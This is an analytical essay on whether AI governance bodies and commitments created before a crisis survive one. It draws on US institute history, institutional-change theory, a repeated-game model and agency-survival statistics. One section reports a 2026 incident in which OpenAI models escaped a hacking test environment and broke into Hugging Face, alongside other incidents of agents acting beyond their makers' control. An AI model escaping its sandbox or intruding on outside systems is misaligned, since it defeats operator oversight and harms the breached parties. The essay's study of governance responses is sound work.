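# Whether AI governance institutions built before a crisis survive it

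## The question, the institutions and the possible outcomes

In November 2023 the United States announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the known and emerging risks of the most advanced AI models, Rappler reported at the time. By November 2026 the institute had a new name and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

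AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies, company policies and promises meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Most of it is very new. Between 2023 and 2025, governments and companies wrote commitments, opened testing institutes and drafted reporting rules, nearly all before AI had caused any major accident. That order is unusual. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) contrasts it with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, where people built trust and working routines over decades, typically after some event had forced them to act. A calm-period institution is a rule, body or promise designed before any major failure of the thing it governs. What happens to such institutions in a crisis?

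The answer matters because much of the case for building institutions early assumes that they will still be doing their job when people need them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. It also argues that the response works best when governments can draw on existing institutions and monitoring, and that attempts to build these from scratch afterwards are likely to fail. Its evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. Three cases are limited evidence, and they mainly concern whether existing institutions are useful in a crisis rather than whether they come out of it intact. A testing body could be indispensable in the first month of an emergency and have lost its testing work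 by the end of the year.

### Four kinds of calm-period institution

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to keep. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. A later accord, signed after the calm had ended, is a clearer example. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt internal controls, to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding"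 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time. The companies therefore run the arrangement themselves, and it depends on their goodwill, their concern for their reputations and perhaps the thought that a broken promise might lead to a law. As of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

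A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and Mengesha describes their common parts. Each company defines levels of capability or risk and tests its models for early signs of reaching them. It promises to withhold a model or halt development if the required safeguards are missing, and it names the people or committees who decide. Mengesha finds the frameworks strong on decisions inside one company but weak on what several companies and governments would do together if prevention failed, so the people in charge might be having the critical conversations for the first time during a crisis.

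These frameworks, too, depend largely on goodwill, since the company that writes the policy can rewrite it. Some of the loosening is provided for in advance. Anthropic has noted that it can lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without one, which Mengesha treats as a relaxation of the commitment. There is a sensible argument for this, because one company's restraint adds little safety if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. But it means that a company can weaken its safeguards without breaking its framework. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework, which gives the document some legal basis, though the company still decides most of what goes into it.

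An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its current name. The American one has had three names. It began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, in response to an executive order, which a later president can revoke without asking Congress. NIST (2023) invited companies and researchers to join through cooperative research and development agreements, under which members contribute things like expertise, models, data or computing infrastructure. The American arrangement therefore rests on contracts that no company has to sign. Agreements with developers are still "voluntary" under the mandate that NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is titled with the body's present name.

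The evaluation regime covers who tests a model, when, against what standard, and who sees the result, so an institute is only one part of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by outside assessors whom companies select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also run their own tests. The American centre, for instance, recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Z.ai had released that model for anyone to download, so the testers did not need permission. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, government testers depend on access that the developer can refuse.

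An incident-reporting duty requires a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describe a report as a formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing, however, is continuous and goes in every direction among developers, researchers and governments. Reporting is the only kind of pre-crisis institution that lawmakers have made a legal requirement in several places. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024, and California in its law of 2025. American federal guidance only recommends reporting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published in October 2026 with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, lists "Notify Government" as the ninth of ten voluntary practices.

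### Shock, crisis and the incidents of 2026

A shock is an event that abruptly changes what officials or the public believe about a risk and calls for a quick response. A crisis is a shock that combines serious threat, urgency and uncertainty. An institution that handles a shock well may still fail in a crisis, when ministers want an answer the same day and nobody yet knows what has happened.

People disagree about whether AI has had its first major crisis. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of their hacking ability, its models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was one of several incidents that year in which AI agents acted outside their makers' control. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers regard the OpenAI incident as the first real case of a long-feared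 loss of control. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that for several days OpenAI's employees did not know what their models were doing.

Yet the immediate consequences were limited, as Booth also says, and no mass harm is known to have resulted. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, asked which way the company had erred. The phrase "warning shot" stuck, and by late August OpenAI was using it too, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. The phrase partly supports both views, because it implies that the incident was serious but did little direct harm.

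No official scale exists for AI that could settle the argument. In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so that people in different countries can quickly grasp how bad an event is. For AI, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so for now a harmless escape inside a laboratory and an attack on a hospital fall into the same category.

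The Hugging Face breach meets the uncertainty part of the definition, because the company went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The threat was more potential than actual. Urgency is the hardest of the three parts to show, because people who do not know about an intrusion cannot be making urgent decisions about it. It is much easier to show that the breach was a shock. Within a week, dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence, and many of the same firms had signed a letter urging Washington not to ban models that anyone can download. The White House accord and the federal guidance on incidents followed within three months.

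This limits what anyone can infer from 2026. An institution that came through the year in good order has passed only a mild test, which is weak evidence of how it would fare after an attack that killed people. If an institution lost its function under such light pressure, that is more informative, provided the pressure was the cause.

### Six things that can happen to an institution

A body consists of a name, staff and a budget. Its function is the job its founders created it to do. One can survive a crisis without the other. Suppose a country opens a Model Testing Office in 2024 with 60 staff and a budget of 20 million a year. Its only task is to test every advanced model from the country's own developers before release and publish the results. In 2026 a model escapes from a laboratory, and newspapers cover it heavily. Six outcomes are possible for the office.

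| Outcome | Meaning | At the Model Testing Office |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The institution goes on with the same job and much the same means | Staff test the next model as planned and publish the result |
| Strengthened | It keeps its job and gains powers or resources | Parliament lets the office demand access to any model |
| Repurposed | The body continues but has a different job | The minister sets the staff to studying foreign rivals' models |
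| Bypassed | It exists on paper while others take the decisions elsewhere | A cabinet committee clears each model before the test report arrives |
| Discarded | The government abolishes the body, or the maker of a rule or promise withdraws it | The minister closes the office |
| Captured | It comes to serve the firms it oversees, or a political patron, instead of its public purpose | Developers decide which test results the office may publish |

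Now suppose the minister keeps the office and doubles its budget to 40 million, and its staff grows to 100. The staff assess foreign companies' models for the trade ministry, while the country's own developers hire auditors of their choosing. Because nobody independent now tests the domestic models before release, the office's original function has ended and the outcome is "repurposed", not "strengthened", despite the larger staff and budget. If the minister had instead closed the office and moved half its testers to a product-safety regulator with the legal power to block a release, the office would have disappeared but its function would have been strengthened.

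Commitments and frameworks have no staff to count, so the only test of their function is whether the company still does what it said it would do. Bypass and capture are the easiest outcomes to miss, because neither requires a change to any official document. The six outcomes can also overlap. An agency can gain money and lose its independence in the same month, and it should then be described by what happened to its function.

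Reasonable people will still disagree over particular cases. In June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A sceptic could call the institute repurposed, because the centre's present mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Both descriptions are partly true, because the centre still tests models but also does things that a safety institute would not obviously do.

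### Comparing before and after

Comparing the same five things before and after a shock can reduce such disagreements. The first is the mandate, meaning the tasks that the governing text assigns. A new name alone does not show that the mandate has changed. In September 2026, for example, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with the president's preferred "Super Intelligence", and the American centre changed its title to match. The second is legal power, which determines whether the institution can compel a company to hand over a model, file a report or delay a release, or can only ask.

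An institution's budget has to be judged against its workload, because a flat budget is in practice a cut when models become more numerous and powerful. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has.

Independence depends on who appoints and dismisses the head, who the staff answer to, and who picks the testers. It can conflict with the need for funding. Critics of the centre's informal line to the White House told ABC News that White House officials might alter or mute its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring more prominence and perhaps more funding, and both could be right.

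Publication matters because outsiders cannot judge work they cannot see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August and had not released it. NIST still lists new guidance from the American centre and a draft on evaluation methods that is open for comment until February 2027, but reports on how safely particular AI systems perform are missing. Congress began asking about those reports in August, and they are the documents the public would most want after an incident.

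A difference between the two dates is not enough to show that the shock caused it. The American institute's first renaming came about thirteen months before the Hugging Face breach, and NIST (2025) attributed the reform to President Trump's direction, so it resulted from a change of government. The centre's director also lost the post before the breach, within days of starting in April 2026. The request to report to the White House is harder to attribute. It seems to have come after the summer's incidents, but the administration had already remade the centre once and might have made the request anyway.

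When an institution changes after a shock, the first things to check are whether the change was already under way and whether the officials who made it gave the shock as their reason, though they may have used it to justify something they already wanted to do. Comparing the institution with similar bodies abroad helps more. Britain's institute faced news of the same incidents under a different government, so a change that appears in Washington but not in London probably has a local cause. If a shock and a change of government arrive together, or the shock brings the government down, no comparison will cleanly separate their effects.

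## What theories of institutional change predict

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much shocks matter to institutions. Some hold that institutions stay stable for long periods and change in short bursts, usually when an upheaval makes change easier. Others think that most change is slow and that upheavals get too much credit. Economists ask who gains from a rule and who would gain from breaking it. Nearly all of this work predates AI governance, so applying it to testing institutes and company promises takes some extrapolation.

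### Critical junctures

A critical juncture is a brief period in which the usual constraints loosen and a few people's decisions can set an institution's course for a long time. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, require that decision-makers' choices be much more likely to affect the outcome during the period than before or afterwards, and that the period be short compared with how long its effects last. A decade can therefore be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the following year.

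The idea of a critical juncture depends on path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to become harder to reverse as people adapt to it. Economists often illustrate this with the rule of the road, where drivers happen to favour one side and eventually everyone has to follow. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that the actual history had more to do with power. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore want researchers to reconstruct what leaders, officials and judges decided in a crisis and what alternatives they had.

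A juncture for one institution may not be one for another. A cyberattack could open the law on computer crime to revision without affecting the body that tests AI models. A juncture also doesn't have to end in change. If ministers seriously considered closing an institute but kept it, that was still a juncture. Capoccia's earlier work on interwar Europe covered democracies that survived their crises as well as those that collapsed, because a study of collapses alone could not show which decisions made the difference.

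Path dependence suggests that the AI governance arrangements of 2023 to 2025 are fragile. A two-year-old testing institute has few former staff in influential jobs, and companies have hardly begun to organise their work around its reports, so closing it causes little disruption. Older bodies are harder to abolish because they have had time to build these ties.

Critical juncture theory is hard to refute because it is consistent with both upheaval and restoration. To guard against this, Capoccia and Kelemen ask for evidence that a different choice was possible and that decision-makers considered it. It is too early to say whether 2026 was a critical juncture for AI, because nobody can yet compare how long the upheaval lasts with how long its effects last.

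### Gradual change

In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen classified the ways institutions change without a dramatic break. They complained that other researchers tended to understate such change or record it as minor adjustment. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe four types of gradual change. Displacement replaces the old rules with new ones. Layering adds new rules on top of or beside the old ones, which can alter how the old ones work. Drift happens when the world changes and nobody updates the rules. Conversion also leaves the text unchanged, but people exploit its ambiguities to use it for a new purpose.

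Mahoney and Thelen give an example of conversion during an economic crisis. The Socialist government that took office in France in 1981 passed laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level representation that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining weakened. Reinterpretation can also strengthen an institution. The US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 with deliberately weak powers, and over the following years officials, campaigners and courts stretched the law into one of the strongest affirmative-action regimes in the world.

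According to Mahoney and Thelen, the type of institutional change to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can block change and how much discretion the rules leave to the people who interpret and enforce them.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

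A company's safety framework is likely to stay on its website while the company applies it more leniently, because the company interprets its own thresholds and usually nobody outside can veto its interpretation. A detailed reporting duty in a statute leaves less room for interpretation and takes a legislature to repeal, so opponents may do better to add an exemption or a parallel scheme than to attack the duty itself. Drift, in which a rule stays the same but its effect changes, is a particular danger where a law fixes a technical threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, and developers later reach the same capabilities with less.

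A crisis may move an institution from the top row to the bottom. Chatham House argues that crises make new governance possible partly because they speed up decisions and weaken vetoes. But weaker vetoes also leave existing rules vulnerable. Opponents who could previously only add rules around an institution may then be able to replace it.

Mahoney and Thelen also describe "opportunists", who have no strong wish to keep or end an institution. Their inaction normally protects it. They join its opponents once change looks likely or inevitable, and a shock can create that impression quickly. However, Capoccia later argued that incumbents who control the timing of reform can channel, delay or prevent it. For example, a minister who wants to save an institute can order a review due a year later, after press attention has faded.

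### Policy windows and focusing events

One influential theory starts from the limits of government attention, which *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes as too small for all but some problems to reach the agenda. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, offers an explanation of which ones do. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises it as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have developed, and political conditions such as the national mood. A policy window is a short opportunity to join all three.

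In Kingdon's theory, change depends on people who join problems, policies and politics. He called them policy entrepreneurs, "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", a definition that Petridou, Sparf and colleagues take up in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*. Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared advocates of change to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who will miss it if they are not ready to paddle. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone has used them, because attention jumps to a different problem.

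Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the sudden events that open many policy windows. Birkland defines a "focusing event" as one that is relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effect depended heavily on whether a community of experts and advocates already existed. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after earthquakes. No comparable group lobbied after hurricanes, which produced less debate about prevention.

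An AI safety institute could be the core of such a community, with staff who understand the problem and a proposal already prepared. But it is also an obvious target for blame, and people who want to abolish it can use the same policy window. AI incidents may not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because a developer will often learn of a failure inside its own systems before officials do and can choose how to present it.

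Kingdon's framework explains how an issue reaches the agenda better than it explains what happens to an institution that already exists. DeLeo and colleagues describe more recent attempts to extend it to how policies are carried out and ended. They also report that researchers do not always use its terms in the same way. They judged that 334 of the 3,459 articles that cited the framework from 2014 to 2022 actually applied it.

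### Ratchets and capture

The economic historian Robert Higgs expected emergencies to have more lasting effects. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government grew through a ratchet. In a war or depression, the public demands action and officials take new powers. When the emergency passes, they give up only some of those powers, because new agencies have acquired clients, courts have accepted new precedents, and people have got used to a larger state. Higgs compared the government after the crisis with where it would have been if the earlier trend had continued, not just with its size beforehand. That is the right comparison, but it is difficult because it requires estimating the trend. Higgs cared more about the scope of the state's authority than about its spending.

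For AI, a ratchet would mean that emergency powers to inspect models or restrict their release outlast the emergency. This would not necessarily help a safety institute, because giving the powers to an intelligence agency or a ministry of defence would strengthen the state but bypass the institute.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A regulator can keep new competitors out, hold back substitutes or support prices. Each firm has a great deal at stake in such decisions, while each voter has very little and seldom follows them. An AI company might therefore welcome a licence that costs it 1% of revenue but would bankrupt a start-up. Voters pay more attention for a while after a shock, so capture should be harder just after an accident than a few years later.

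People allege regulatory capture much more often than they prove it, and Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which firms weaken a regulation that still does some good. Under this standard, a government that cuts a testing budget because it dislikes regulation has not been captured by AI companies, even if they welcome the cut.

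### A voluntary commitment as a repeated game

In Stigler's theory, firms act through the state. The state doesn't enforce voluntary commitments, and game theory can help explain when firms will keep them. Suppose a company earns *r* in each period in which all the firms keep a joint promise. If it breaks the promise, it earns *t* once, while the others still comply, and *p* in every later period, because the others stop complying too or because customers and governments turn against it. Assume *t* > *r* > *p*. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. It is low for firms that are impatient or doubt whether the industry will exist in its present form in a few years.

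Keeping the promise for ever is worth *r* + δ*r* + δ²*r* and so on, which adds up to *r*/(1 − δ). Breaking it now is worth *t* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, the firm complies if

δ ≥ (*t* − *r*)/(*t* − *p*).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The table uses *r* = 10 throughout, for a firm with a discount factor of 0.7.

| Situation | *t* | *p* | Threshold | Value of complying | Value of defecting |
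|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 14 | 6 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 28.0 |
| Shock raises the temptation | 22 | 6 | 0.75 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Shock also worsens the consequences | 22 | 2 | 0.6 | 33.3 | 26.7 |

Before a crisis, the firm complies comfortably. A shock might raise *t*, for example because a rival has withdrawn its product and thousands of customers need a replacement within days. The same firm then defects, even though it is no greedier or less patient than before. If the shock also makes the public angry enough to punish a defector severely, *p* falls to 2 and the firm complies again. The effect of a shock on a promise therefore depends on whether *t* or *p* moves further.

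Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) introduced the idea that temptation varies with conditions in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, which models firms that tacitly keep prices high. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can capture the whole market, so its gain from cheating grows with current demand, while its punishment depends on expected future demand. Cheating is therefore most attractive in a boom. The firms in the model anticipate this and lower their prices together, just enough to make cheating unattractive. Rotemberg and Saloner found support in price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high. AI companies might similarly loosen a shared commitment together when temptation is greatest, without any company openly breaking it. The model also implies that cooperation gets harder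 as the number of firms grows.

Expecting shocks can weaken an agreement before any shock arrives. Suppose that each period has a 10% chance of a temptation like the one in the second row, and that when it comes all the firms defect together and earn 6 per period from then on. Complying before the shock is then worth 30.8 instead of 33.3. If the chance rises above about 29%, complying is worth less than the 28 a firm gets by defecting at once, and the agreement collapses before any shock.

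Rotemberg and Saloner assume identical firms that observe everything and punish a cheater forever. AI developers differ in size and finances, and rivals cannot easily see whether a company ran the safety tests it promised. Punishment may also be short. If everyone forgave a defector after one period, the firm in the table would defect even in calm periods, because it would gain 4 now and lose 4 next period, a loss worth only 2.8 today. The model also leaves out firms that never signed, employees who care about safety, and honest disagreement about what a vague promise requires. It doesn't explain what determines *p* either. A government that can fine a company or block a release lowers *p*, so a promise may last longer beside a strong regulator than in place of one.

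### Would a warning shot produce good policy?

Many people who worry about advanced AI hope that a warning shot, alarming but limited in its harm, would bring the rules they have failed to get in calm times. The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that this depends on preparation, because existing proposals almost entirely determine what a legislature passes in a crisis. The examples are American. A three-page Treasury proposal set the terms for the 2008 bank rescue. A cybersecurity commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on them. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support formed the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of 11 September 2001.

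These are good examples of prepared ideas winning, but all three crises ended in legislation, so they are no evidence about crises that produced no law even though a proposal was ready. They also do not show that a prepared text determines what happens afterwards. The Treasury asked for the bank rescue money to buy banks' troubled assets, but soon used it to buy shares in the banks. And gabsherm acknowledges that in all three cases the winning ideas came from relationships inside government. Outside campaigners for AI safety would be competing with more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, which by gabsherm's account leaves the industry better placed than the campaigners.

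Sceptics doubt that people would interpret the event correctly. If someone used AI to help design a pathogen, investigators might never find out, given that the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Repeated small cyberattacks may simply accustom people to them. Even people who agree that AI was responsible can draw opposite conclusions, because an attack by AI agents is a reason both to restrict such agents and to buy better ones for defence. The second conclusion had powerful supporters after the Hugging Face breach, when Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build defensive AI tools. If a hostile state carried out the attack, people would probably be angry at that state, and those who wanted to build military AI faster would gain influence.

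Both sides expect whoever has an explanation and a plan ready to benefit from a shock, but they disagree about who that will be. Chatham House takes a middle position, arguing that crises often produce some kind of governance but do not reliably produce good governance. The sceptics' case is strongest against the hope that a warning shot would stop or sharply slow AI development. It is weaker against more modest hopes, such as a larger budget for a testing body, because a government that wants more AI for defence may also want to know whether that AI works.

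### Predictions that evidence could contradict

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical junctures | Changes to powers and budgets cluster soon after a shock, and similar bodies diverge according to who was in office | Change is spread evenly over the years, or similar bodies fare alike whoever governs |
| Gradual change | Companies keep the wording of their promises and weaken the practice; legislatures add exemptions to detailed laws | Outright withdrawal and repeal are more common than reinterpretation and amendment |
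| Policy windows | Reforms passed within months closely follow texts from before the shock | Officials draft major reforms from scratch after the event |
| Ratchet | Emergency powers outlast the emergency and exceed the earlier trend | Powers lapse on time and budgets return to the trend |
| Capture | Regulators lean towards firms as attention fades, after firms have worked for that result | Regulators stay strict for years, or soften without any pressure from industry |
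| Repeated game | Companies loosen promises when the commercial prize jumps, unless the penalty grows too | Companies loosen them just as often in quiet periods, whatever the penalty |

Some of these predictions can already be tested against the record of 2026, especially those about company promises and prepared texts. Ratchets and capture take years to appear, and AI governance is too new to show either, so evidence on them has to come from older fields such as finance and nuclear power.

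## Statistical studies of which public bodies last

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never die. They reasoned that an agency wins the support of the groups it serves and the legislators who fund it, and so becomes safer with age. In *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of the American agencies that existed in 1923, about 15%, had disappeared by 1973.

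Lewis (2002) objected in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's comparison favours durable agencies because it leaves out every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman also looked only at the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than elsewhere.

### Survivors and hazard rates

An invented example shows how much it can matter to leave out short-lived offices. Suppose a government has 100 offices in 1980 and closes 10 of them by 2020. Over the same forty years it opens 200 new offices and closes 120 of those. A researcher who compares the 1980 list with the 2020 list will miss these 120 offices because they appear on neither. The researcher will count 180 offices, of which 10 have closed, a death rate of under 6%. The government actually ran 300 offices and closed 130 of them, or 43%.

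To study how long public bodies last, researchers can follow every body from its founding. Many will still be open when the study ends, so researchers cannot just average the lifetimes. Instead, they estimate a hazard rate, the probability that a body ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 offices open together and 10 close in the first year, that year's hazard is 10%. If 18 more close in the second year, the hazard is 20%, because only 90 offices were left. An office still open at the end of the study counts as at risk until that date and then drops out of the calculation.

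Most of the studies below use a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature of a body or its surroundings multiplies the body's risk of ending, called the hazard. A multiplier of 2 means the body is twice as likely to end in any given year as an otherwise similar one.

### American agencies

Lewis studied the 426 agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997 and that appear in the government's official manual. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 251 of them, or 59%, although the paper reports 62%.

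Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, asked how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age. After they removed temporary bodies and a few misclassified ones, 398 agencies remained, of which 227 had ended. They argued that politicians close an agency only after learning that it is ineffective or disloyal, and that they learn this from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closure also costs money and is almost impossible to undo, so politicians have reason to wait for more evidence. The risk should therefore start low, rise for some years and then fall. In the data it peaked at about five years.

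Carpenter and Lewis's models put the peak in risk anywhere from five to twelve years after founding, and their paper's conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. When they estimated each year separately, they could not distinguish the risk in year two from that in year five, and the rise from year one to year five was only borderline significant. But there is little sign that the first few years are safe, and the AI institutes founded in 2023 and 2024 are still in that period.

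The table converts Carpenter and Lewis's Cox estimates into multipliers.

| Circumstance | Multiplies the yearly risk of closure by |
|---|---|
| A statute created the agency, rather than an executive order | 0.35 |
| A departmental order created it, rather than an executive order | 0.7 |
| The president's party differs from the one at its founding | 1.6 |
| One party holds both the White House and Congress | 1.6 |
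| The country is at war | 2.6 |
| Unemployment is one percentage point higher | 1.2 |
| The federal deficit is $100 billion larger (in 1995 dollars) | 0.7 |

Legal basis has one of the largest effects on how long an agency lasts, since ending a statutory agency normally takes an act of Congress. Part of the difference may come from political support, since Congress tends to legislate for bodies that already have broad support, which would protect them under any legal form. The American AI institute began without a statute of its own.

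Politics matters about as much. The risk rises most when one party controlled both Congress and the White House at an agency's founding and the other party now controls both. Lewis put the combined increase at 236%, or about 3.4 times the baseline risk, apparently by adding the separate effects. But effects in a Cox model multiply, and multiplying the same estimates gives nearly five times the baseline risk. Lewis also reported that agencies in this position were about 20% less likely to last ten years.

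The AI institute was in a milder version of this position in 2025. It was created under a Democratic president and a Republican House, and now faced a Republican president and a Republican Congress. On Carpenter and Lewis's figures, those two changes together multiply the risk of closure by more than two and a half, not counting the higher closure rate they found under Republican presidents.

Congress sometimes tries to insulate an agency from the president, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether such agencies outlast others, because if they do, presidents will find the government harder and harder to manage. Carpenter and Lewis conclude from earlier evidence only that some insulated agencies last longer than uninsulated ones. Because insulation protects an agency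 only while it exists, Lewis suggested in 2002 that detailed statutes or budget rules might bind later politicians better than the agency's structure does.

Performing well may protect a public body less than one would hope. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, executive agencies that missed performance targets were not at higher risk of closure. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when those agencies attracted heavy media attention, as they would in a crisis.

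### International organisations

Scholars of international relations made the same assumption about treaty bodies. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) tested it on 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or headquarters. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist, on average 23 years after their founding. About a fifth of those ended within ten years.

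The average of 23 years leaves out organisations that still exist, so it understates how long international bodies last, whereas Kaufman's figure is biased upward. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015, after more than a century. Overall, many international bodies die young, but those that survive their first few decades can last a very long time.

Bodies with many members and those open to the whole world survived better than small regional ones. Technical and scientific organisations had a lower risk of ending than economic ones, but the First World War gives some reason to doubt that being technical would protect AI testing bodies. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended because of the war, including both security organisations but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The technical survivors set standards for things like postal services and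 weights and measures, which had little military value. A conference on standardising Europe's railways also survived on paper, but because armies moved by rail, France and Germany fought for control of it, and it was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. In its military value, advanced AI is more like the railways than the post.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020) found in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* that staff size was the strongest predictor of survival among 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. They chose the sample to represent different regions and policy fields, and added a few prominent organisations. Thirty-six organisations died outright, 16 were replaced by a successor and 9 were absorbed into another organisation, three outcomes that other studies often combine. Organisations with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk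 of outright death that smaller ones had, depending on the model. Only four large organisations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large secretariat can broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for replacement funding when a member stops paying. They acknowledge that causation may run the other way, since governments give more staff to organisations they value. Gaps in their data could also exaggerate the result. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of those without numbers had failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they coded the organisation as small, so some failed organisations could have been counted as small only because their records were poor.

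*The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations end at much lower rates than minor ones, and that only 21 major organisations have ended since 1815.

Debre and Dijkstra found that, contrary to their expectations, withdrawal rights, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates did not lower an international organisation's risk of death. Negotiators put these features into treaties partly so that organisations can adapt under pressure. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. The departure of a dominant regional power, however, was associated with survival, and many such powers later returned, often after reforms.

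### Wars and recessions

In most of this evidence, war raises the rate at which organisations end. About 19% of existing international organisations ended in the 1910s, 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, against 5% in the 1980s. The rate rose again to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended without a world war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) adds case studies in a later article, *What kills international organisations?*, and concludes that outside shocks are a leading immediate cause of death and that organisations are most vulnerable when they are new, have few members or lack a central structure.

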